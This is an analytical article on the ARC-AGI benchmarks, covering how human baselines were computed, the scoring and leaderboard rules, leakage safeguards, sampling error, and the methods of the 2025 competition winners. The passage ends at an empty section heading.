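ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%, which means that at least two testers solved each task, not that any one person scored 100%. Each tester attempted an average of 33 of the 1,848 test inputs, so the study could not show what one person would score on all 120 semi-private tasks. The panel's score was bound to be 100% because the designers had discarded every candidate task that fewer than two people solved.

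The forum post calls the leaderboard misleading because it lists people at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, so a reader would conclude that the second test is slightly easier. The post traces the 98% to one of the two people who had tried all the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and objects to comparing one person's score with the 100%, which pools the successes of hundreds of people.

But the 98% may also be a pooled figure. According to a note below ARC Prize's launch table, the human results for ARC-AGI-1 came from the public evaluation set, not the private one. In H-ARC, 97.8% of those public tasks were solved by at least one worker within two attempts. If that is where the 98% comes from, neither the 98% nor the 100% is an individual's score. The criticism of the 100% line holds whether or not the 98% is pooled.

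The Foundation justifies the 100% line as showing that people can solve the tasks. Chollet and colleagues required at least two people to solve each task for the same reason. A task may contain a mistake or be impossible to work out from its demonstrations, and a system's failure on it would not be evidence of the system's abilities. Pooling different people's results is reasonable for this purpose, and the 100% line is best understood as the highest score the tasks allow.

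LeGris and colleagues similarly distinguish competence, which is whether any person can solve a task, from performance, which is how well people typically do under particular conditions and for particular pay. The two can differ widely even when they are calculated from the same answers. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 abstraction and analogy tasks, the average participant scored 69%, but 96% of the tasks were each solved by at least two participants. The benchmark kept the other eight tasks. ARC-AGI-2's designers would have removed them, which would have raised the second figure to 100% and the average to at most 72%.

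A single AI system's score is therefore better compared with the human average than with the panel's score. The equivalent of the panel would be a group of AI systems credited with every task that at least two of them solved, and such a group could easily score higher than its average member. But the forum post's title was premature if the human average is 60% or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the two systems its author had in mind, had scored 52.9%. Later systems passed all these averages by a wide margin.

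The Foundation gave more detail when it tested 458 people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* again describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, but it lists how many people attempted and completed each public game. All 10 people who attempted one game completed it, while only 2 of 14 completed another. ARC Prize also changed the human standard for efficient play from the second-best player to the median player because one lucky run had too much influence on the old standard.

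### How hard tasks can pass the two-person minimum

Two successes prove that a task is solvable, since hardly anyone would guess a whole grid correctly. The task may still be hard, because a small group of testers will sometimes include two people who can solve a task that most people cannot.

Suppose only one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people chosen at random try it. The chance that none solves it is (8/9)⁹, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one does is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 39%. That leaves a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the task passes. The table gives the same calculation for other tasks and for groups of seven, which is closer to the study's 7.25 attempts per test input.

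| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance of passing with 7 testers | Chance of passing with 9 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 18% | 26% |
| 1 in 4 | 56% | 70% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 98% |
| 3 in 4 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of very hard tasks that got through depends on how many the designers started with. The forum author estimated from the chart that over 300 candidate tasks, more than a fifth of the total, were each solved by fewer than two people. With so many hard candidates, some tasks of similar difficulty probably passed by luck.

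Selecting tasks this way also inflates the human average if the same results are used to choose the tasks and to calculate the average. Suppose nine people try a task that only one person in nine can solve. The task passes only if at least two of them solve it, and tasks like this that pass have 2.3 successes on average. Their recorded success rate is therefore about 26%, although only 11% of people can solve them. The effect is negligible for easy tasks, but new testers would probably score somewhat below 60% to 66%.

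The final check by two outside testers may have removed some of these tasks. If those testers had not taken part in the selection, few tasks with a one-in-nine solve rate would have survived, because two new people would both solve such a task only about 1% of the time. But Chollet and colleagues refer to the main study's chart when they describe this check, so they may be counting the original successes again.

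### Ambiguous tasks

A tester could also fail by finding a sensible rule other than the designer's. ARC Prize acknowledged at launch that some tasks have "explicit ambiguity". It allows two attempts partly so that a solver can try two readings, and partly to make up for ambiguity the designers did not intend.

Researchers have described ARC tasks whose demonstrations fit more than one rule. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) examines an ARC-AGI-1 task, 3a301edc, in which an arithmetic rule and a structural one both reproduce all five demonstration outputs, so a solver cannot choose between them by checking the demonstrations. The rules differ only on the test input, where the arithmetic rule is off by one cell. In an example from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), blue lines turn a red box blue, but the demonstrations do not show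 whether a line has to pass through the box or only touch it. The same paper describes most ARC tasks as unambiguous.

Because solvers get two attempts at each task, ambiguity would lower an ideal solver's score less than the forum author suggested. The author thought many ARC-AGI-2 tasks might have two or three equally valid answers, which would limit even an ideal solver to an average of 50% or 33% on them. With two attempts, a solver who saw all the valid answers would always succeed on tasks with two, and would succeed 67% of the time with three and 50% with four. A tester who noticed only one answer would do worse, so ambiguity could still explain some human failures.

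But ambiguity cannot be the main limit on scores unless the systems had learned which readings the designers prefer, perhaps from the training tasks. If every task had three equally good answers, no solver could expect to score more than 67%, yet the best result in December 2026 was 91.25%.

If an ARC-AGI-1 task had a good alternative reading, many of the wrong answers should be the same grid. LeGris and colleagues divided the number of different wrong grids for each task by the number of submissions. This ratio rose steeply as success rates fell, with a correlation of −0.88 on the evaluation tasks, so people who failed hard tasks tended to give different wrong answers. They seem more likely to have been confused than to have followed another plausible rule. However, part of the correlation comes from how the ratio is defined, because a task that everyone solves has no wrong grids.

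### Pay and skipped tasks

Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by moving on. The forum author argues that this lowered the success rate, which is plausible given the amounts involved. A typical tester solved about 16 test inputs in a sitting, worth at most $80, or about 90 cents a minute. Spending another five minutes on a difficult task could therefore mean losing up to $4.50 in other bonuses, nearly as much as the $5 for solving it.

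Chollet and colleagues observed that most people worked through their tasks in order, as instructed, and occasionally went back to one they had not solved. The times are also evidence against people abandoning hard tasks after a few seconds. Such short failures would have pulled the median time for all attempts below the median for successful ones, but it was slightly higher, so the typical failure took at least as long as the typical success. People may still have given up after three or four minutes on tasks that needed ten.

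Some skipping would not have lowered the human average. A tester who looked at a task for four seconds and moved on had not made an "attempt" under the study's definition, so the task did not count as a failure. An AI system, by contrast, scores zero on any test input it does not answer correctly.

H-ARC provides a partial test of the argument, because its workers had a fixed number of tasks and no time limit. They could gain little by rushing, although their low pay also gave them little reason to persist. With two attempts per task, they averaged 60.2% on tasks from ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder.

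## 2025 to 2026: the evaluation rules and what they count as success

The Foundation has two official ways of scoring systems on ARC-AGI-2. In its annual competition on Kaggle, teams submit programs that run without internet access. For its Verified Leaderboard, the Foundation runs systems itself, mostly commercial models. It also hosts a community leaderboard, where developers report most of the results themselves. All three use the same definition of a correct answer, but their tasks, limits on computation and checks differ.

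### Scoring an answer

An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. A looser standard would reward systems that had understood very little. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that the output has the same dimensions as the input in about 70% of the pairs in the public evaluation set. In those pairs, if the rule changes only a few cells, a program that copied the input would get most of the grid right. ARC Prize mentions in its guide that some teams track the share of correct cells while they develop a system, but that share doesn't count towards the official score.

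The solver gives two answers for each test input and gets credit if either is correct. In the competition, the solver submits both together, so it cannot use the failure of the first to improve the second. Reproducing the demonstration outputs earns no credit by itself. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports an experiment in which an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, was asked to write its rules as programs. Of the 98 programs that reproduced every demonstration, 22 gave the wrong grid for the test input.

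Most tasks have one test input, but some have two or three. ARC Prize's documentation for the dataset counts a task as solved only if the solver gets every test input right. The published scores give partial credit instead. The table applies both rules to three invented tasks.

| Task | Test inputs solved | Credit in the published score | Credit if all inputs must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
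| B | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average | | 72% | 33% |

The official description of the 2026 rule is unclear about whether a task can earn partial credit. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, a matching answer scores "1 for that task", but the final score is "the average across all task test outputs". The winning scores show that partial credit is given. The 2026 score, 91.25%, equals 109.5 tasks out of 120, which is impossible without partial credit. The 2025 score, 24.03%, equals 28⅚ tasks, and sixths arise when some tasks have two test inputs and others have three.

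If the private set stayed the same in both years, these scores can't be plain averages over all test inputs. A score of exactly 91.25% would require a set of this size to have 160 or 240 test inputs, and no whole number of correct answers out of either total gives 24.03%.

A system may therefore have fully solved fewer tasks than its score suggests. The 2026 winner lost credit worth 10.5 tasks. It fully solved at most 109 tasks (90.8%), if it failed ten completely and got half credit on another, and at least 99 (82.5%), if it got half credit on 21. The lower figure is unlikely but possible, since 29% of the candidate tasks that the Foundation tested on people had two test inputs.

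### The Kaggle competition

| | Competition | Verified Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Open-source programs | Mostly commercial models |
| Tasks behind the official score | 120 private | 120 semi-private |
| Internet access | None | The Foundation sends tasks to the company's servers |
| Limit on computation | Four L4 GPUs for 12 hours | $10,000 per run |
| Tools and harness | Anything that fits on the hardware | None by default |
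| Limit on pretraining | None | None |

In the procedure Chollet and colleagues describe, a team submits a notebook, which is a program that runs on Kaggle's servers. The program gets four Nvidia L4 GPUs and 12 hours to answer all 240 hidden tasks, half semi-private and half private. Kaggle then shows the semi-private score on its "public leaderboard", although the tasks are secret. The private score, which decides the ranking, stays hidden until the contest has closed and the team has published its solution.

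Without internet access, a program cannot copy the hidden tasks to an outside computer or ask a commercial model to solve them. The hardware limit stops teams from raising their scores with huge amounts of computation, as o3-preview did at its higher setting on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's page for the 2025 competition values the computation for one run at about $50, double the 2024 allowance. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* divides the $50 by 120 tasks, which gives 42 cents each. Since a run covers 240 tasks, 21 cents is the better figure, and it is close to the 20 cents that Chollet and colleagues report for the 2025 winner.

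The time limit is tight for a model that reasons at length. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that the 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs. On the competition hardware, Qwen3.8-27B produces about 490 tokens a second, which allows about 62,000 tokens per input, enough for one long attempt but not two. With a cap of 88,000 tokens per attempt, the program ran out of time before it reached many of the inputs and scored 18.9%. With a cap of 64,000, it scored 26.8%. A competition score therefore depends partly on how well a team divides its computing time among the inputs.

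The rules don't limit what happens before the run. A team can start with any suitable open model, however much its developer spent on training, and train it further on generated puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To fit the model on the four GPUs, the entry's developers removed some of its components and stored many of the remaining parameters at three bits each. The competition therefore limits computation during the run but not prior knowledge or experience, the two quantities that Chollet's 2019 formula divides by.

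Teams still receive many scores on the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in 2025. One team later made 189 runs on that set for *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. A program tuned too closely to the semi-private tasks should lose its advantage in the final ranking, which uses the private set.

Teams must release their own work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and any outside code they use must be open source. Other researchers can then run a winning program and look for tricks, such as stored answers. Teams publish before they learn their private scores, so they cannot keep a method secret after seeing that it scored well. However, a developer can release a model's weights under an open licence without releasing the training data, so outsiders may still be unable to find out which puzzles the model had seen.

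### The Verified Leaderboard

A score is verified if the Foundation itself ran the system on the semi-private set. For a commercial model, staff write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level, token limit and prices. The Foundation's software, described in ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), then sends the tasks to the company's servers and collects the answers, retrying if a connection fails. The prompt contains the grids as lists of digits and, as Chollet and colleagues report, doesn't mention ARC or the colours.

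The model has to return a grid directly. By default, ARC Prize gives it no code execution, web search or agent harness, and discloses any exceptions. Web search could leak the hidden tasks, and a harness designed for ARC could raise the score without any improvement in the model. But ARC Prize can't control what runs inside a company's own service. Chollet and colleagues expect companies to build general versions of such harnesses into their services, which a ban on outside harnesses would not affect.

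In the last quarter of 2025, the Foundation added a separate category, "Model Refinements", for harnesses built around commercial models. The first one it verified, from the company Poetiq, raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 23 percentage points and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Listing such systems separately lets readers see how much of a result comes from the harness.

Each verified score comes from a single run, which keeps costs down and prevents a company from repeating a test until it gets a lucky result. However, the Foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels, so a company that quotes only the best score still benefits a little from chance. Answers missing from a run count as wrong. When technical failures make it impossible to complete a reasoning level, the Foundation omits that level and explains why.

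The $10,000 limit allows about $83 per task. At its higher setting, o3-preview would have exceeded this many times over, since its run on 100 tasks cost about $456,000 even by the later, lower price estimate.

The Foundation calculates costs from the retail prices of tokens. Suppose a task has one test input, and each of the two attempts uses 6,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the task costs 6 cents for input and $1.50 for output, or $1.56 in all. If the model's provider halved its prices, the cost would fall to 78 cents, although the model would do the same computation. The reported cost is therefore what a customer would pay, and only a rough guide to efficiency.

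ARC Prize generally tests commercial services only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well on many kinds of problems, and so has less reason to specialise in ARC. The rule excludes obscure systems built only for the benchmark, but it does not rule out that a large company trained on ARC-like puzzles. A company can do that and still serve its customers well, and it has more reason to when a high score brings publicity.

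### Secrecy and independence

In 2024, the Foundation's first leaderboard for commercial models used the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* acknowledged that the solutions were on the code-sharing site GitHub and that many leading models had trained on GitHub data. A model could therefore score well on these tasks by remembering the answers.

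Hidden tasks prevent this only as long as they don't leak. The Foundation requires every company whose model it tests to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, which forbids keeping the semi-private tasks after the test. Outsiders have to trust that companies comply, and ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It plans to release a new version roughly once a year so that companies face fresh tasks. The private set is never sent to commercial models, so it avoids this risk but cannot be used to test them.

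The Foundation also tracks the difference between each system's public and semi-private scores. If models do better on the public tasks because they have seen them, and the semi-private tasks then leak, the difference should shrink. But a small difference is hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-2 because the designers matched the two sets for difficulty. It could mean that a model had seen both sets or neither.

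Three academics review the testing policy: the psychologist Todd Gureckis of New York University, who co-wrote H-ARC, and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. They advise the Foundation on which outside claims to verify and on suspected cheating, but they don't check individual results. If the Foundation finds that someone cheated, it can remove their scores, announce the removal, and ban them from future tests.

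Some of the AI companies whose models the Foundation tests also give it money or computing credits. The Foundation discloses these donations and says that donors get no special access to hidden tasks and no influence over the tests. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. The Foundation also promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or of the test if the model is already public, so a donor cannot hide a poor score. These protections are sensible, but the Foundation enforces them itself.

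### The community leaderboard

Anyone can submit a result to the community leaderboard through GitHub. The Foundation reviews submissions only lightly, and most scores come from tests the developers ran themselves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the Foundation runs only the tests on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The other results come from public tasks, so a developer may have studied the answers or repeatedly adjusted the system until the score rose.

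The Foundation selects a few exceptional submissions for verification. These systems can use the internet and call commercial models, but their code must be public and run in under 12 hours. Running costs cannot exceed $10,000, and the Foundation refunds up to $2,500. Staff inspect the code for anything that might record the hidden tasks or send them to an unknown service, then replace the public tasks with semi-private ones and run the code. They accept an ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than three percentage points.

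### Changes for 2026

The competition's testing conditions hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. Entries still ran offline on four L4 GPUs for 12 hours, gave two answers per test input and competed on private scores. The main changes were to the prizes.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching 85% on the private set | $700,000 Grand Prize | $150,000 bonus |
| Highest private scores | $50,000 among five teams | $275,000 among eight teams |
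| Grand Prize awarded for | Reaching 85% | The best written account of a solution ($275,000) |

The Foundation had also said that the 2025 Grand Prize required a cost of about $2.50 per task. Any entry that ran on the permitted hardware would easily have met that condition.

ARC Prize revised the 2026 prizes during the year. According to an earlier version of its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the top scorer would receive $425,000, subject to an interview and conditions on the type of solution. ARC Prize explained that it would award the Grand Prize even if nobody reached 85%, because this was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. Under the revised rules, judges gave the Grand Prize to a written account, using six equally weighted criteria. This reduced the reward for combining many programs to gain the last few points, but made the largest prize depend on the judges' opinions.

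Under the rules, the bonus would go to the first eligible solution to reach 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the threshold and shared the money.

### Sampling error with 120 tasks

A score on 120 tasks is an estimate of how well a system would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the tasks are a random sample and each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is:

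> √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 120)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction. At a score of 50%, the formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120), or 4.6 percentage points, and at 85% it gives 3.3 points. Partial credit makes the error slightly smaller. The last column of the table shows the range of true success rates that would fit each score, calculated with Wilson's formula, which also works for scores near 0% or 100%.

| Score | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% range |
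|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6 | 1% to 8% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 18% to 33% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 41% to 59% |
| 85% | 3.3 | 78% to 90% |
| 91.25% | 2.6 | 85% to 95% |

Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores below 5%, or six tasks, as meaningful, because a system can get a few tasks right through crude shortcuts. The ranking of the models that scored between 1% and 3% in spring 2025 is therefore almost meaningless.

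In September 2025, a program by Jeremy Berman achieved a verified score of 29.4% on the semi-private set, and one by Eric Pang achieved 26.0%. The gap is 3.4 points, or about four tasks. If the two programs had faced separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, much larger than the gap.

Berman's and Pang's programs faced the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Only tasks that one program solved and the other failed help to separate them. Berman's four-task lead would be clearest if his program solved every task that Pang's did, plus four more. Even then, two equally good programs would split four such tasks four to nil, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time. To meet the usual 5% standard, one program must solve at least six tasks that the other fails, a lead of 5 points, and fail none that the other solves. If each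 program solves some tasks that the other fails, the lead must be larger.

The scores therefore don't show that Berman's program was better. The costs do differ clearly, at $3,648 for Berman's run and $476 for Pang's.

A full comparison of this kind requires results for individual tasks. The Foundation publishes these results for public tasks, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* page collects results for 80 systems. Readers generally have only the totals for the semi-private set.

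Scores also vary when the same system is run on the same test again. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a standard deviation of 1.94 points between identical runs of one small model that scored around 30%. A fine-tuned version averaged 33.1% over five runs, but its best run scored 34.9%. Most of the uncertainty at this level comes from the choice of tasks, since the total standard error is about 4.2 points. The Verified Leaderboard has only a single run of a commercial model, which isn't enough to estimate how much the model's score varies between runs.

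The same arithmetic shows a problem with the three-point check. The public and semi-private sets contain different tasks, so the standard error of the difference between a system's two scores is about 6.5 points if it scores 50% and 4.6 if it scores 85%. If both sets were random samples, a system that had memorised no answers would fail the check about 64% of the time at 50% and about half the time at 85%. Matching the sets for difficulty lowers these failure rates, but the designers matched them mainly on human results, and people and AI systems find different tasks hard. The check can still catch a system that has memorised the public answers, but it would miss one that had seen both sets.

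### Comparing scores from different tracks

The rules of a track can change a score by more than the sampling error. In the Foundation's test without a 12-hour limit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on the semi-private set at a high reasoning setting. It first scored 26.8% on the same tasks under competition conditions. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes how the researchers then raised the competition score to 44.0%. They fine-tuned the model, but most of the gain came from better scheduling and from having it write programs and check them against the demonstrations. The Verified Leaderboard doesn't normally allow such checks. Its scores for commercial models therefore mostly measure the model, unlike competition scores, which measure a whole program.

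Even within the competition, a team has two scores, one on the semi-private set (shown on the public leaderboard) and an official one on the private set. NVARC, the 2025 winner, reported 27.64% on hidden tasks, probably the semi-private set, but its official score was 24.03%. The gap is well within the sampling error, so it is only weak evidence of overfitting. The two scores are still easy to confuse. Frieder reports 87.22% from the public leaderboard, which is not directly comparable with the winner's 91.25% on the private set.

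Scores on the community leaderboard require the most care. ARC Prize lists an unverified score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system by the company Noemon, above the competition winner's score. Noemon's score is labeled as coming from the public training tasks, which are generally easier. That label may be wrong, because a small model called TRM has the same label next to its 7.8%, which *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* attributes to the public evaluation set. The listed costs may not be comparable either. Noemon's $4 is probably for one task, while Berman's $3,648 covers the whole run, or about $30 per task.

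## 2025: what small systems achieved in the offline competition

The 2025 competition ran from 26 March to 3 November, and none of its 1,455 teams came near the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task. The ARChitects, the 2024 winners, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The fourth- and fifth-place teams each scored below 7%.

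The table compares these official scores, from Chollet and colleagues, with the same teams' semi-private scores. ARC Prize (2025) announced MindsAI's 15.42% without saying which set it came from, but it was probably the semi-private one.

| Team | Semi-private set | Private set | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | Language model with 4 billion parameters |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | Masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters |
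| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | Language model with test-time training |

All three scores fell, by 2.8 to 5.1 points. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but a slightly harder private set or overfitting to the semi-private set would also explain why all three fell.

### Test-time training

The top three entries all used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights for each task before it answers. Details vary between teams. The ARChitects, in their own account of the competition, describe a version with these steps:

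1. The program makes variants of the task by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. It changes every grid in a variant in the same way, so the variant still has a consistent rule. A rule that moves objects down, for example, might become one that moves them to the right.
2. In each variant, the program hides at least one output grid from the demonstrations. The model predicts the hidden cells from the remaining pairs, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The ARChitects ran 128 of these training steps per task, each with a different random variant.
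3. The adapted model generates answers to the real test input, usually from several variants of it. The program converts these answers back to the original orientation and colours.
4. The program submits the two answers with the most support.

One task can yield about 29 million variants, because a grid has eight orientations, counting reflections, and there are 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten colours. The variants add a human assumption, that a task still makes sense when it is turned round or recoloured, but no new observations of the rule.

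That assumption can rule out some wrong answers. In the two-by-two task where one cell's colour fills the grid, a model could learn to copy the left-hand colour. This shortcut fails when the grid is mirrored and the coloured cell is on the right, so training on both versions pushes the model towards the intended rule.

The simplest way to measure support in step 4 is a vote. The ARChitects' 2024 program, which they improved during the first half of the 2025 contest, used probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every grid it could write, and the program searched for all the grids with a probability above a cut-off. The team lowered the cut-off from 17% to 7%. Since the probabilities of different grids cannot add up to more than 100%, this raised the maximum number of candidates per search from 5 to 14.

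The program then calculated how probable each candidate was in up to 32 variants of the task and multiplied the results, so a low probability in even one variant counted heavily against a candidate. For example, if candidate A had probabilities of 60%, 50% and 2% in three variants and candidate B had 30% in all three, A would win a vote by two to one. The program would choose B, because its product is 2.7% and A's is only 0.6%.

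This improved version of the 2024 program reached 16.94% on the semi-private set in August 2025. MindsAI's third-place entry also combined test-time training with answers from many variants, and it used tokenizer dropout, which randomly varies how the program splits its input into tokens.

### NVARC's synthetic puzzles

NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 method and trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model. It cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens, enough for the ten colours and a few markers. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that the training data contained 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic (generated by computer). ARC-AGI-2 itself has only 1,000 public training tasks.

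According to NVIDIA, models that reason at length were too slow for the competition's time limit, so its team did that reasoning beforehand. The team's software broke puzzles into concepts and generated new puzzles in stages, using progressively stronger open models. During the contest, the small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them to each task.

Even this took up most of the available time. On the competition's hardware, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* measured 193 to 870 seconds of test-time training per task, and 517 to 1,371 seconds for the whole task. The competition allows an average of 720 seconds of one GPU's time per task. The $0.20 per task covers only this run, not the cost of generating the puzzles and training on them beforehand.

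The puzzles seem to have helped NVARC a great deal. Using a method related to the ARChitects' and a model half the size, NVARC scored 27.64% on the same hidden tasks, about 13 tasks more than the ARChitects' August score. NVARC changed other things too, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. ARC Prize describes NVARC's winning system as an ensemble that also included components based on the Tiny Recursive Model, explained below.

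The ARChitects had less success with synthetic puzzles of their own. They trained a model to write programs that draw screens resembling old video games, and then tried to turn the screens into puzzles. Only about one in every 50 to 100 results seemed new and interesting enough to keep. Adding 150 of these puzzles to the training data improved performance too little to justify continuing. This is little evidence against NVARC's approach, which used several hundred times as many. The ARChitects' final model was also trained on ARC-like puzzles that other researchers had generated. All such training counts as experience in Chollet's formula, but it does not lower a competition score.

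### The ARChitects' masked-diffusion model

The ARChitects replaced their language model late in the contest because it wrote each grid one cell at a time and could not correct earlier cells. This made it weak on tasks that require trying several arrangements, and it also had trouble with diagonal lines.

Their final entry used LLaDA-8B, a masked-diffusion model. Such a model learns by predicting randomly hidden output cells from everything that remains visible. To answer, it starts with every output cell hidden, predicts them all at once, then repeatedly revises the whole grid. The team also changed how the model represents position, giving each cell a place in two dimensions instead of in a line of text.

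Masked-diffusion programs usually hide some of the predicted cells again before each new pass. Five days before the deadline, the ARChitects found a method that worked better. The model represents each colour and the marker for a hidden cell as lists of numbers, which can be added together. The team added the marker to every cell and fed the result back into the model, for 102 passes in all. This gave the model its current guess for each cell along with the signal that normally means the cell needs to be filled in. On hard tasks the answer tended to switch between a few grids, and the program submitted the two that came up most often.

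The model needed the dimensions of the output grid in advance, so a second model predicted them and was right about 85% of the time. When given the correct dimensions, the main model solved about 30.5% of a set of evaluation tasks held out of training. Together, the two models should have solved about 26% (0.85 × 30.5%). They scored 21.67% on the semi-private set, and the team suspected that it had overfitted its methods to the evaluation tasks. The gain over the August program was just under six tasks, too few to establish that the new model was better.

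### The Tiny Recursive Model

The judges also awarded prizes for papers, and two of the three main ones went to papers on systems that start with random weights and use no language model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) won first prize for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. The paper presents TRM as a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient had published in June. HRM has 27 million parameters in two networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely. Its designers based this arrangement on the brain.

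TRM has a single network with two layers. It works with three quantities, each stored as numbers: the input grid *x*, the current answer *y*, and a hidden state *z*, which serves as working memory and need not resemble a grid. One cycle consists of two kinds of update:

> six times: z ← network(x, y, z)
>
> then once: y ← network(y, z)

The first update revises the working memory using the input, *x*, and the current answer. The second revises the answer using the working memory. The same network can do both because only the first update includes *x*. Each improvement step has three cycles of seven network runs, and the program takes up to 16 steps, so the network runs up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times. This gives its two layers the depth of a 672-layer network without the extra parameters.

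During training, the program compares the answer with the correct grid after each improvement step and adjusts the weights. It then continues from the same *y* and *z*, so the network learns to improve an unfinished answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau calls this deep supervision.

For ARC-AGI-2, TRM trained on the benchmark's 1,120 public tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a related collection, with 1,000 variants of each example. Training took about three days on four H100 GPUs. The data included the demonstration pairs of the public evaluation tasks, but not the answers to their test inputs. TRM then answered 1,000 variants of each test input, and the most common answers became its final answers.

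| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without recursion | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that TRM beat much larger language models on ARC-AGI-2, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9%. This is striking for such a small network, but TRM's 7.8% score represents only about nine solved tasks, and its true rate is likely between roughly 4% and 14%. TRM had also trained for three days only on ARC-style puzzles, while Gemini was a general-purpose model.

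The paper tests TRM's components one at a time on difficult Sudoku puzzles, not on ARC. In these tests, two layers did better than four, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to larger networks overfitting when data are scarce. Such results may not carry over to ARC, since replacing self-attention, a standard component, with a simpler one raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4% but cut the ARC-AGI-2 score from 7.8% to 2.4%.

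### CompressARC

CompressARC, which won third prize, has a network of about 76,000 parameters and learns from even less data, since it trains only on the task it is solving. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) bases the system on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them.

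The two-by-two task shows why a short description can contain the answer. Suppose the goal is to write the shortest program that prints every grid in the task, with any grid allowed as the missing output. The program could list all the cells, but it is shorter to list only the inputs and add the instruction "fill the grid with the colour of the coloured cell". For the test input, this instruction gives four green cells. Any other answer would require an exception, which would make the program longer.

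Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu use a neural network as an adjustable program. It receives random numbers, *z*, and turns them into a full set of grids. Training minimises an estimate of the description's length:

> L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

The first term compares the distribution of *z*, which has mean μ and covariance Σ, with plain random noise to measure how much information *z* has to carry. The second term measures the information needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. Memorising each grid separately would put a lot of information into *z*, but *z* can carry much less if the network uses a pattern that all the pairs share. The same pattern then fills in the unknown output. Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes per task.

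Liao and Gu tracked this process on an ARC-AGI-1 task in which lines divide the grid into boxes and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 steps, the network reproduced the dividing lines. After 350, it gave most boxes the right colour, and by 1,500 it usually produced the correct answer. By then, only 4 of the 18 arrays that make up *z* still carried information, including the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person might state the rule. This was a lucky run. In some repeats, one of the four arrays lost its information, and the system typically failed.

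CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks. A standard image-processing network, trained on the same demonstrations, solved 0.75%, so simply fitting a network to the examples is not enough. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored about 4%, below the 5% that Chollet and colleagues regard as meaningful.

CompressARC has no training data beyond the task it is solving, but a good deal of prior knowledge is built into its design. Its designers built the network so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a task changes the answer in the same way. They also gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. These operations let it extend a pattern over short distances but generally not long ones. The designers used the public training tasks to help them design the network, so some of its success on new tasks is due to what they learned from those tasks.

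### Which components produced the scores

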